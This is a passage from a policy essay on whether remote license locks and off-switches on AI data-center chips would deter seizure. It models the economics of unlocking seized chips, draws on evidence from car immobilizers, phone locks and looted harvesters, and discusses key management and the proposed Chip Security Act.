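and the average per chip is F ÷ n + c. If the $1 billion project that Petrie designs against spent its whole budget on research, the cost per chip would be $100,000 for 10,000 chips, $10,000 for 100,000 and only $2,000 for 500,000.

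For comparison, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a chip of the company's new Blackwell generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Someone who can legally buy a chip for $40,000 would rather do that than spend $100,000 unlocking one. For someone with 100,000 chips to unlock, the research is well worth its cost, as long as c is small.

The captor also loses chips to breakage and loses time. Suppose that the research costs $1 billion and takes 18 months, that each chip then costs another $5,000 to unlock, and that one in five breaks in the process. Suppose too that a new chip is worth $40,000 and loses value steadily over three and a half years. After 18 months, four-sevenths of its value remains, so each chip seized is worth on average

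$40,000 × 0.8 × 4/7 ≈ $18,300

before the cost of unlocking it. The table shows the results for three sizes of haul.

| Chips seized | Worth with no lock | Worth once unlocked | Cost of unlocking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.4 billion | $0.18 billion | $1.05 billion | −$0.87 billion |
| 100,000 | $4 billion | $1.83 billion | $1.5 billion | +$0.33 billion |
| 500,000 | $20 billion | $9.14 billion | $3.5 billion | +$5.64 billion |

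On these assumptions, unlocking is worthwhile only for a captor with more than about 75,000 chips. Even then, a captor with 100,000 chips keeps only 8% of what they would have been worth without a lock, and a captor with 500,000 keeps 28%.

The per-chip cost of unlocking, c, matters more than the research budget. If a firmware flaw brought c close to zero, a captor with more than about 55,000 chips would profit from unlocking them. If only circuit editing worked, at the $17,000 to $35,000 per chip estimated above, the captor would barely profit or would lose money, however many chips it had.

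Preparation helps the attacker most. It could obtain a few locked chips years ahead, do the research in advance, and avoid the 18-month delay. With 100,000 chips, its net gain would then be $1.7 billion instead of $0.33 billion. The next time it seized chips of the same type, it would have no research to pay for and would gain $2.7 billion. An owner can counter this by changing the lock's design with each generation of chips, so that old research loses its value.

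The chips are also worth more than their market price to a country under export controls, which may be unable to buy them at any price. If they were worth $80,000 each to that country, unlocking 100,000 of them after the 18-month delay would net it $2.2 billion.

### Thieves, companies and states

A gang that steals 1,000 chips can't afford serious research into unlocking them, since even a $10 million project would add $10,000 to the cost of each chip and might fail. Signed firmware, rollback protection and prompt repair of known flaws would probably be enough to stop such a gang. But somebody else could do the research and sell the result. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China had all been locked, a single business unlocking them for every smuggler could have recouped $1 billion in research costs by charging about $1,500 for each. The lock on a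 stolen chip therefore has to withstand an attack funded by the whole black market. A lock that a cheap firmware exploit could open would not, but embedded blocks that an attacker had to defeat chip by chip might.

A company that runs or rents locked chips has more money than a thief but also more to lose, as long as it operates where courts can reach it. It could tell only a few trusted employees about the tampering, and any of them might report it. But employees may also go along with it; Petrie and Aarne recall that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in modifying cars to cheat on emissions tests. Exploiting a software flaw would be the company's best option because it leaves the hardware untouched. Tamper evidence and random inspections are a sensible standard for such companies, provided someone also checks what firmware the chips are running.

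A state can attack openly and employ far more people. The draft SL5 standard is designed for attacks by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. At $250,000 a year each, salaries alone would use up that budget in four years, about as long as an AI chip stays useful. A government in a hurry could hire more people, and one that had expropriated a very large site would have good reason to. The owner should assume that such a government will eventually unlock some of the chips. A good lock can still keep the cost of unlocking each additional chip high, so that most are obsolete before anyone gets to them. No public test has measured that cost for an AI accelerator. A firmware-only lock probably wouldn't keep it high for long, and a state that had planted a flaw at the factory could have the chips running on the day it seized the building.

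## What locked equipment is still worth to the person who took it

A captor who can't unlock the chips, or hasn't yet, still holds a data center in which almost everything except the accelerators works. The fourth premise is that these leftovers are worth little. In the first section's notation, the seized equipment is worth V with working chips and R with locked ones, and taking it costs K. If unlocking isn't worth the trouble, the seizure still pays whenever R is greater than K. The lock therefore deters only attackers whose costs fall between R and V. Attackers with lower costs will seize the equipment for the leftovers, and those with higher costs wouldn't have seized it even with working chips.

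### Servers, power and buildings

An AI server typically contains eight accelerators, two ordinary processors, memory modules, storage drives, network cards and power supplies. A license lock disables only the accelerators, so whoever seized the server can still use the ordinary processors for databases or scientific computing. They can also pull out the memory modules and drives by hand and sell them to anyone who runs servers. The accelerators' own memory is much harder to reuse because it is sealed in with each accelerator's processor. Someone would have to separate the memory chips without breaking them and then build a device that could use them.

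Locked equipment is worth more to someone who already has unlocked equipment of the same type. Hardware fails often in large clusters, and a smuggler can't send a faulty server back to the manufacturer. A few racks of locked servers could supply circuit boards, cooling parts and cables for a long time.

A host government or an army that seizes a data center also gets the building, power supply, cooling and grid connection, which a thief can't take. These matter most to a captor with other chips to install. Where a new grid connection takes years, a building that already has power might be a large part of what a government wants.

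R depends heavily on the captor. Suppose, using invented figures, that a site has $4 billion worth of accelerators, $1 billion of other server and network equipment, and $2 billion of buildings, power and cooling. A smuggler takes the servers but not the building, and sells the parts that still work for half of what they cost. A government without replacement chips gets the same for the parts and uses the site as an ordinary data center, worth a quarter of what the site cost. A government with replacement chips keeps the full value of everything except the accelerators.

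| Captor | Haul with working chips (V) | Haul with locked chips (R) | R as a share of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% |
| Government without replacement chips | $7 billion | $1 billion | 14% |
| Government with replacement chips | $7 billion | $3 billion | 43% |

On these figures, even a perfect lock wouldn't deter a government that had replacement chips if expropriation cost it less than $3 billion in lost rent, taxes and foreign investment.

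### Model weights, data and designs

Locking accelerators stops future computing on them but doesn't remove the results of past computing, such as a trained model's weights. If a company spent three months training a model on 100,000 accelerators, the weights are the product of 216 million chip-hours, 180 times what the captor would get, on average, from the time left on the accelerators' daily licenses. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up one terabyte and fit on a single drive. The captor doesn't need the locked chips to use the model, since a few hundred accelerators elsewhere can run it.

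Encryption can protect model weights on the drives if the owner keeps the keys elsewhere. But chips that are running a model need the weights in usable form, so someone who captured a working site could try to copy them from the chips' memory before the licenses expired. Retreating staff would have reason to cut the power, which clears that memory and also locks the chips if they have embedded off-switches. Customers' data needs the same protection, because a captor could sell it or threaten to publish it.

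A captor can also take chips apart to learn how they work. This requires only a handful of chips, so capturing another hundred thousand adds almost nothing, and a state that already has smuggled chips of the same type would learn little. Copying an advanced design also requires a factory that can make it, and very few can. The most useful discovery would probably be a way to defeat the lock, which would make the chips easier to unlock but no more valuable while locked.

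### Ransom

The captor might also sell the locked chips back to their owner, who could renew the licenses and use them again. Similarly, criminals often try to blackmail the owners of locked iPhones into unlocking them, according to heise online's *House of stolen iPhones*.

Under the last section's assumptions, a $40,000 accelerator would be worth about $28,600 to its owner after one year. If the captor could get $1,000 for its parts, both sides would gain from a sale back to the owner at any price between those two figures. Splitting the difference gives $14,800 per accelerator, or almost $1.5 billion for 100,000 of them.

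The actual ransom would probably be lower. The owner couldn't be sure that nobody had tampered with the chips, and its government might forbid the payment. An owner known for refusing to pay would also be a less attractive target. Still, a ransom could easily be worth more than selling the equipment for parts.

### Engine immobilizers

Some of the best evidence on how thieves respond to locks comes from cars. An electronic engine immobilizer blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by joining wires. The European Union required immobilizers in all new cars from October 1998, and manufacturers had begun fitting them as standard a few years earlier.

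Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, compared thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. The device became standard on some models in 1995 and on others as late as 1998, which helped to separate its effect from those of a car's age, its year of manufacture and the general trend in theft. Each year thieves took about 3.9 of every 1,000 cars without a standard immobilizer and 1.9 of every 1,000 with one. After the statistical adjustments, the rate for cars with the device was still about half the rate for the others. (The working paper gives the reduction as 72%, but it reads a difference of 0.72 in natural logarithms directly as a percentage. The conversion is 1 − e<sup>−0.72</sup>, or 51%.)

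Part of that gap arose because thieves turned to older cars. The estimates, converted in the same way, imply that thefts of cars without the device rose by about 30% once protected cars of the same model were on the road, though this figure is imprecise. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), accounts for this shift and puts the net reduction in car theft at 40%. It calculates that manufacturers had to fit 34 cars to prevent one theft, which at €50 per car cost €1,700, a small sum compared with the price of a car.

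The device reduced theft least among the most expensive cars. By the working paper's estimates, converted as before, thefts fell by about half for city and economy cars, a little under 30% for compact and mid-size cars, and about 15% for executive cars, though the last estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Before the device became standard, thieves had taken new executive cars about four times as often as new city cars. Police investigators thought that joyriders and people who wanted a ride home after a night out gave up more readily than professionals who stole cars for resale or parts. A professional could steal the key from the owner's home or haul the car away on a flatbed truck. About ten years after immobilizers appeared, thieves also learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the key.

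American data are more encouraging about attractive targets. General Motors began fitting immobilizers in 1986 and put them on many of its most stolen models. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, compared these with similar American models without immobilizers. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, annual thefts of new cars in the General Motors group fell 78%, from 9.5 to 2.1 per 1,000, while thefts in the comparison group fell 4%. Thefts of Chryslers and Hondas rose as General Motors and Ford protected their cars, probably because some thieves switched to them. Farrell argues that such switching fades as unprotected cars become scarce, and that the Dutch study measured it in the years when it would have been highest.

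Farrell also reports that better security in the United Kingdom nearly ended joyriding but not theft for resale or parts. To curb the trade in stolen parts, a 1984 American law required manufacturers to put identifying numbers on 14 parts of the cars most at risk. According to a government evaluation that Farrell cites, thefts of marked cars were as much as 20% lower than expected when the cars were new, but the effect seemed to vanish within two years. The evaluators suspected that professional thieves had learned to remove the numbers. Serial numbers on server parts would probably do no better, unless each part was also locked to work only in authorized machines.

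Car makers have also added a lock to cars they had already sold, much as a chipmaker might add license checks through a firmware update. Theft claims for Hyundai and Kia cars rose from 2021, partly because social media videos showed how to steal those without an immobilizer. From February 2023 the companies offered a software update that lets the car start only with a key in the ignition. The Highway Loss Data Institute (2025), in *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses*, found 46% fewer theft claims for cars with the update than for eligible cars without it. Claims for theft of the whole car were 52% lower. The analysis adjusted for the driver's age, the car's location and other factors, but owners who installed the update may also have been more careful in ways the data didn't capture.

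Cars with the update also had 50% more vandalism claims. The institute suggests that thieves damaged them while trying and failing to steal them, even though each updated car received a warning sticker for its window. An attacker who doesn't know about a lock, or doesn't believe in it, can do a lot of harm before finding out that it works.

A state that seizes AI chips is much more like a professional car thief than a joyrider, because it wants particular equipment and can spend time and money getting it to work. It also has fewer alternatives than a car thief, since a host government can expropriate only the sites on its own territory and an army can take only what it reaches. Smugglers are the most likely to switch to unlocked chips, which would remain plentiful for years.

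### Stolen phones

Phones are a closer match for AI chips in one respect, because a locked phone needs a remote server's permission before a new user can use it. Apple introduced its lock in September 2013. Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015) reported that in the following 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and smartphone thefts in London fell by half. Officials announced these figures in cities whose leaders were campaigning for laws to require such locks. The figures only compare thefts before and after the lock was introduced, so other causes may explain part of the fall.

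Some thieves may have switched brands. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, discussed San Francisco police figures in which thefts of Apple devices fell by 38% and thefts of Samsung devices rose by 12%. Apple devices were still by far the more popular with thieves, so a large shift between brands seems unlikely.

The early success of remote locks against phone theft didn't last in London. Thefts there rose from 64,000 in 2023 to 80,000 in 2024, according to Oman Observer's *London became a hub for phone theft. Now we know why*, although the locks had been common for years. AppleInsider's *Apple accused of cashing in as UK battles phone theft surge* puts the street value of the phones stolen in 2024 at £20 million, or about £250 each.

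Many stolen phones go to China. One smuggling network sent up to 40,000 there in 2024 and 2025, about 40% of phones stolen in London at the time, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. In Shenzhen's electronics markets, a locked iPhone sells for around 30% of the price of an unlocked one, according to AppleInsider's *How stolen and locked iPhones are being broken down in China*. A trader insisted that buyers couldn't break the lock and wanted the phones only for parts. MacRumors' *How Stolen iPhones Travel From Western Streets to Chinese Markets* (2025) describes a market with buyers for every component, including screens, circuit boards and chips, and a building in Hong Kong where wholesalers openly advertise phones as "iCloud locked."

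Thirty percent is enough because phone thieves risk so little. People reported about 106,000 phones stolen in London between March 2024 and February 2025, and the Oman Observer article reports that police charged or cautioned only 495 people, about one for every 214 phones. When K is close to zero, a lock has to remove nearly all of a phone's value to deter anyone.

British politicians doubt that most stolen phones are used for parts. In the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons technology committee, says the phone companies offered no evidence for that claim. The committee pointed to police figures, reported by The Independent, that 78% of stolen devices later connected again. In March 2026 the Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft* described gangs exporting phones and reselling them in working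 order within days, sometimes for more than they cost new in London.

The disagreement matters for AI chips because the two explanations call for different remedies. If buyers mainly want parts, the lock works but R is too high. If new owners are using the phones, the lock has failed or the thief got around it. For example, a thief who snatches a phone from someone's hand gets it unlocked. An army might similarly capture a data center while its licenses are still valid and its staff are still logged in.

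In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that Apple had changed its security system worldwide to make stolen phones harder to reuse or resell. Early data showed that nobody had managed to reactivate a significant number of the stolen phones in a recent sample. Phone thefts in London had fallen by 18% over the previous 12 months, but the fall coincided with a police campaign that made hundreds of arrests, so it is too early to credit the new lock.

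Selling parts should be less of a problem with locked AI accelerators than with locked phones. A stolen phone can supply a replacement screen, and millions of people break theirs. Most of an accelerator's value lies in one sealed package, and a good lock disables all of it. That leaves a thief with heat sinks and connectors to sell, which would probably fetch well under 30% of the accelerator's value. A state that wanted AI computing would have even less interest in those parts, unless it needed spares for accelerators it could already run.

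### The harvesters from Melitopol

The case that looks most like a wartime seizure is a theft by Russian soldiers, who occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister, 2022), a CNN report, describes how troops emptied a John Deere dealership there over several weeks. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. Some of the machines traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the looters found that they couldn't turn the harvesters on because someone had locked them remotely.

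Much of this account comes from one local contact, whom CNN didn't name for safety reasons. The German broadcaster DW adds some support, reporting that a Ukrainian dealer had posted about the thefts on Facebook and that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad commented that a remote lock had stopped its own missing machines from working.

The lock kept the looters from using the harvesters, at least at first, but it didn't prevent the theft. The looters learned about it only after hauling the machines across a war zone, so the fifth premise, that the attacker knows about the lock beforehand, didn't hold. GPS showed where the machines had gone, but they remained in Chechnya. CNN's contact had heard that the looters were working with consultants in Russia to bypass the lock, and thought they could make some money from spare parts in any case. A bypass may have been feasible, because DW notes that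 some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around its repair restrictions.

Soldiers carried out this theft, but it was not clearly a strategic seizure by their state. According to CNN's contact, rival groups of soldiers came to the dealership at different times of day, which suggests looting for profit. A government that planned to capture a data center would be more likely to learn about the locks beforehand and bring specialists.

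### Limits on Nvidia and Intel hardware

In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia began limiting some of the new cards it sold to about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more cards for people who played video games. The episode shows how long a lock can last when the cards' owners want to remove it and could make money by doing so, although it isn't evidence about theft, because the miners had bought their cards legally.

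The limit on the first of these cards held for about a month, until Nvidia released a test version of its driver in March that removed the limit by mistake. The company withdrew the driver and strengthened the limit on later cards, but by August new mining software could reach about 70% of full speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most of the affected cards, so the limit had lasted about 15 months, becoming less effective over that time. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining.

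Fifteen months is more than a third of the useful life of an AI chip that lasts three and a half years. A lock that held that long would deny a captor much of the chip's value, but a single downloadable program could then unlock every chip. Petrie notes that a license lock would probably be simpler than the mining limit. It would also leave the captor with less, because a chip without a license would do nothing, while miners could always run Nvidia's cards at half speed, or at full speed for some other cryptocurrencies.

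Ansari notes that RAND compared Intel On Demand, Intel's program of paid processor features, with offline licensing. But a processor without Intel's authorization still worked normally and lacked only extras, such as faster compression and encryption. A thief would have lost very little, so the program offers no evidence that a lock would deter chip theft.

### What a state could do with a little computing

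Resale prices can understate what a state would gain from partial use. RAND's milder form of licensing, for example, would leave someone who seized 100,000 chips with the equivalent of 1,000. If the 100,000 chips were worth $4 billion in working order, a buyer might pay about $40 million for the remaining 1% of their computing power, and probably less after allowing for the cost of electricity. That would be a poor return for a thief, but a state that had also copied an advanced model from the site's drives would have enough computing power to run it.

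A state that had lost 99% of the computing power could still run the model, but slowly. If the model normally produced 100 words a second for each user, it would produce one. That would be frustrating in conversation but acceptable for sorting intercepted messages or searching software for security flaws overnight. The state could also run many copies side by side, so it might care little about the lost computing power.

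A state that wanted to train its own leading model, by contrast, would gain almost nothing from the equivalent of 1,000 accelerators, so slowing the chips would be nearly as effective against it as stopping them. An owner who can't tell in advance how a captor would use the chips should prefer a lock that stops them completely, and should keep the keys to its encrypted weights somewhere else.

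## Who controls the off-switch

A state that can't unlock captured chips can still try to force the authorizer to unlock them. The fifth premise is that the attacker believes beforehand that the chips will stop working and stay disabled. An owner can show that a lock works by publicly letting a few licenses lapse. It is harder to convince a government that the people who sign the licenses will keep refusing under its threats.

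### Pressure on the authorizer

Suppose a host government expropriates a site with 100,000 AI chips on seven-day licenses. The authorizer, an American company, takes the site off its approved list. The government then detains 40 of the site's foreign engineers and says it will let them go home only if the licenses continue. It could also threaten to stop gas exports, or to fire missiles at another data center.

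Short licenses split a large concession into many small ones, each of which is easy to justify. A week of licenses would give the government 16.8 million chip-hours, worth about $34 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many people would think that a small price for the safety of 40 engineers. The authorizer faces the same choice the following week, and if it gives way every week for three and a half years, the government gets about 3 billion chip-hours, worth $6 billion.

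Weekly licenses also give the authorizer some leverage, because they lapse unless it signs new ones. The government keeps needing signatures, so it can't release the engineers without losing its hold over the authorizer. Detaining foreigners for years would invite sanctions and worse, so the government would prefer something permanent, such as the private key.

With the firmware version of the lock, the captor could instead demand new firmware with no license check, which the chipmaker could sign and supply without the authorizer's help. Even elaborate safeguards around the licenses achieve little if the chipmaker can be coerced into doing this. Petrie's embedded off-switches don't have this weakness, because their public keys are part of the circuit.

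Before seizing the site, the government has to guess how the authorizer will respond. Let q be the probability it gives to the authorizer giving way for good. Ignoring the possibility of breaking the lock, it expects to gain

q × V + (1 − q) × R − K

which is positive when q is greater than (K − R) ÷ (V − R). In the last section's invented figures, a site was worth $7 billion to a government with working chips. With locked chips it was worth $3 billion if the government had replacements and $1 billion if it didn't. If expropriation costs $4 billion in lost rent, taxes and investment, the seizure pays for the government with replacement chips when q is above 25%, and for the one without when q is above 50%. The authorizer doesn't have to seem immovable, but it does have to seem fairly stubborn.

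### Taking the choice away

American banks faced a similar problem in the 1870s, when robbers kidnapped cashiers and forced them to open the safe. Banks responded with time locks, which kept even the cashier from opening the safe before a set hour.

An authorizer could keep its private key inside a device that never reveals it. Once someone suspended a site, the device would refuse to sign licenses for that site for 90 days, even if its operators wanted it to. Threatening the operators during that time would not get a license signed, so a government that knew about the rule would have no reason to try. A government that didn't know might still harm them.

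The drawback is that the authorizer can't quickly correct a mistake. If it suspended a site of 100,000 chips by accident, the owner would lose up to 216 million chip-hours, worth about $430 million at the same rent. Someone also has to define in advance what counts as a seizure, because a fixed rule doesn't let a person judge unclear cases as they arise. For example, a host government might lock the staff out for a day during a tax inspection, or a court might appoint officials to run a bankrupt operator's site.

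A law that forbids the authorizer to renew would be easier to correct than a device, and therefore less convincing. The host government could threaten the president or legislature that can suspend the law. Those politicians would have to weigh trade and the risk of war as well as what happens to the engineers, but they would have more ways to retaliate than a company has.

### Several signers

Another remedy is to require several people or organizations to agree to each license. The chip could check several signatures, or the signers could each hold part of one key. In the small example in the first section, the private key was 7, and signing the number 4 meant computing 4<sup>7</sup>. One signer could hold 3 as their part of the key and another could hold 4, which add up to 7.

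- The first signer computes 4<sup>3</sup> = 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31.
- The second computes 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 and gets a remainder of 25.
- Anyone can then multiply 31 by 25, which gives 775, and divide by 33. The remainder is 16, the same signature as before.

Neither signer ever holds the 7, and the chip checks the signature in the usual way. With more elaborate mathematics, any three of five signers can produce a signature.

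The table compares some arrangements, assuming that each signer has a 30% chance of giving in to threats and is unavailable on 1% of days, independently of the others.

| Signers needed | Chance that a captor gets licenses by threats | Days a year without new licenses | Signers who can stop the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 3.7 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | less than 0.01 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 0.4 | 2 |
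| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 18 | 1 |

A government with replacement chips needed a chance above 25% for the seizure to be worthwhile, which it would have against the single signer but not against any of the groups. Requiring all five to sign resists threats best, but it stops honest owners' chips from getting licenses for 18 days a year and lets any one signer switch the chips off. A larger group can help with both problems. If five of nine signers must sign, the captor's chance falls to about 10%, and stopping the chips takes five refusals.

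These figures are too optimistic if one threat could sway all the signers. Signers in five allied countries might all give in to the same threat of war, and five would then offer little more protection than one. Signers from countries with different interests would be harder to threaten together, but some of them might sympathize with the captor.

Speed is another difficulty, because a group that licensed 5 million chips every day would have to handle about 58 requests a second. Nobody can review that many by hand, so each signer's computer would approve any request from a site on its list. A hacker who could add a site to enough of the lists would get valid licenses without stealing a key. People would therefore have to approve each change to the lists, which would slow down the opening of new sites but not routine renewals.

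### Stolen keys and deleted keys

Someone who steals the private key can sign licenses for every chip that trusts it. Physical tampering may cost thousands of dollars per chip, but a forged license costs almost nothing and looks exactly like a real one. A state planning a seizure could steal the key years ahead and keep the theft secret. A criminal could sell licenses to smugglers.

People will go after the company that controls a lock, even one much weaker than an off-switch. In early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole internal files from Nvidia and demanded that it remove a limit that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Nvidia did not lift the limit in response. The stolen files included two code-signing certificates, which let Windows recognize software as Nvidia's. They weren't keys for the chips' firmware, but criminals soon used them to disguise malware.

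If the authorizer discovers that its key was stolen, honest owners of chips with the firmware lock can install an update with a new public key. A captor will refuse the update and keep using the stolen key. Chips with embedded off-switches can't change keys, so the stolen key would work on any of them that someone seized later. Petrie's mixture of different blocks would help if the authorizer kept the secrets for the daily and monthly blocks in different places, because a thief would then need both.

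An enemy might also want to destroy the key. If it erased the only copy, chips with the firmware lock would stop until their owners installed new firmware, and chips with embedded off-switches would never run again. Losing a million of the latter at $40,000 each would cost $40 billion. Keeping the authorizer offline for longer than the licenses lasted would also stop the chips, but only until it came back online. Unlike a cut cable, an outage at the authorizer stops every site it serves. An enemy that couldn't reach a country's data centers could disable them all by attacking one office, perhaps on the first day of a war.

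Backups protect against deletion but give thieves more copies to steal. Suppose each copy of the key has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of accidental loss every year. With three complete copies, the chance of losing them all is one in a million, but the chance that a thief gets at least one rises to 3%. Splitting the key among five holders, any three of whom can sign, makes the annual risks of theft and loss about one in 100,000 each. That risk of loss is higher than with three complete copies but still tiny. This assumes the holders' mistakes are independent, so they shouldn't all use the same software or kind of storage.

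A chipmaker could also give each batch of chips its own key. With 50 batches of 100,000, the theft or deletion of one key would affect 2% of the chips instead of all 5 million. The authorizer would have 50 keys to guard, and keeping them all in the same vault would remove most of the benefit. With embedded off-switches, the chipmaker would have to assign the keys at the factory, often before it knew who would buy the chips. A site seized by its host government might then contain chips from a dozen batches, which would make a stolen key less useful to the government but also complicate the owner's renewals.

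### Chips that nobody has seized

An authorizer that can refuse licenses to a captor can refuse them to anyone else, including an ally in a trade dispute or a rival that bought its chips legally. A government can also order an authorizer on its territory to refuse licenses. If an American authorizer licensed the chips at Stargate UAE, for example, the United States could shut down the site even though its Emirati owner, G42, had paid for it and was legally entitled to operate it.

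On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip with no known off-switch that the company had designed to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor. The Chinese government also objects to overt restrictions, and in July 2026 it denounced a set of American chip bills, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

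Buyers who fear a foreign-controlled off-switch can buy unlocked chips from a Chinese supplier, stockpile licenses, or research how to break the lock before they need to. Most of these precautions weaken the lock. A government might do the research with no intention of seizing anything, but if it later decided to expropriate a site, it would have avoided the long delay that makes unlocking unattractive.

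Giving the buyer's government one of the keys might reassure it, but could also make it easier for that government to get licenses by threats. If it is one of five signers and any three can sign, it needs only two of the other four to give in. On the earlier assumptions, its chance of success rises from 16% to 35%, which is higher than with a single outside signer. Requiring four signatures lowers the chance to 8%, but then any two signers can switch the site off by refusing to sign, which is what the buyer feared.

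An owner that holds all the keys to its own chips doesn't have to worry about a foreign authorizer. But it would also have the most to gain from selling licenses to the captor, and the detained engineers would be its own staff. Holding its own keys may still be the best arrangement for a company worried about a hostile host government, since no other government could use the lock against it. The company could bind itself with a rule like the 90-day suspension. Owner-held keys would do little about smuggling, because the owner of smuggled chips is often the smuggler.

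### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Days after the Chinese regulator's summons, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which opposes any hardware control that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia argues that such a control would be "a gift to hackers," because anyone who captured it could use it everywhere. Good security relies on several layers of protection so that one failure can't bring down a whole system, but a central switch would make that possible. The company also expects kill switches to make customers lose trust in American technology. It compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a customer's car.

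The Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the U.S. government introduced in 1993, illustrates the danger of storing powerful keys in one place. It protected people's communications but let the government decrypt them with keys it held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned the program. The comparison with AI chips is weaker in other respects, because a stolen Clipper key could expose private conversations, while a stolen license key lets someone run chips but doesn't reveal their data.

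Nvidia's concern about a single point of failure is sound, since 5 million chips depend on one office in the example above. Splitting keys and separating batches make such a failure less likely but don't rule it out. The concern about consent is easier to meet, because the design doesn't require secrecy and an owner could openly choose a license lock.

Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, and it includes phone features such as "find my phone" in that category. But after a seizure the captor is the user, so a control that the user can turn off would not deny the captor anything. Phone locks deter thieves because only the rightful owner can remove them. A license lock could work the same way if the owner consented to it before the seizure and the captor could not withdraw that consent afterwards. Nvidia's stated objection to permanent controls that the user can't override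 would rule out an embedded license lock, even for owners who wanted one.

Nvidia has moved some way toward tracking its chips. Its chief executive told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that the company had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require newer companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use the software. It verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the Commerce Department can audit them. If an army seized a neocloud's site, however, the software would give the neocloud only a record of the chips it had lost.

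### The Chip Security Act

Supporters of tracking without disabling have come close to getting it into American law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar credited the bill with "denying our adversaries access to computing power."

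On June 28 Huizenga offered an updated text as an addition to the House's annual defense bill. Under this text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data center AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chips to a "destination of concern," meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other that Commerce names. Commerce could accept any of the following, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies:

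- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular confirmation from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed signals between the chips and a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that gives Commerce enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chips

An American company that chose the second option would also have to show that it had continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. It could no longer do so if a host government took them over. Commerce would then have a formal record that the company had lost control, though it would probably already know about the takeover from the news.

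The main deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days |
| Commerce publishes draft regulations | 270 days |
| Commerce issues the final rule and begins to require the mechanisms | 1 year |
| Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years |
| Commerce's power to require those stronger mechanisms expires | 2 years after the assessment |

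If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, companies might not need a basic mechanism until the end of 2027, or a stronger one until the end of 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Rehman, who writes as a concerned reader rather than a lawyer, also objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, which would let a smuggler prepare for them. The June text is weaker than the committee's March text in one respect, because the final rule "may", rather than must, include a duty to report chips that fail verification or show signs of tampering.

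The June text still disclaims a kill switch requirement. It provides that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing makes a device stop or change its behavior outside a permitted area.) This keeps the Act from being read as an order to require kill switches, but it doesn't forbid chipmakers or owners to install them, and another clause preserves Commerce's powers under existing export law. The provision is therefore narrower than the explicit ban that the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, describes. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need new hardware, and it doesn't apply to chips in the United States.

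The later assessment may be the most useful part for anyone interested in locks. Commerce would have to study ways to prevent tampering and unauthorized use, and estimate what it would cost to defeat them "at-scale." That cost largely determines whether a captor would bother to unlock 100,000 chips. But Commerce may put part of its report in a classified annex, so the estimate might never become public. Commerce could also waive the Act's requirements altogether if they hurt American competitiveness too much and other export powers hadn't solved the problem.

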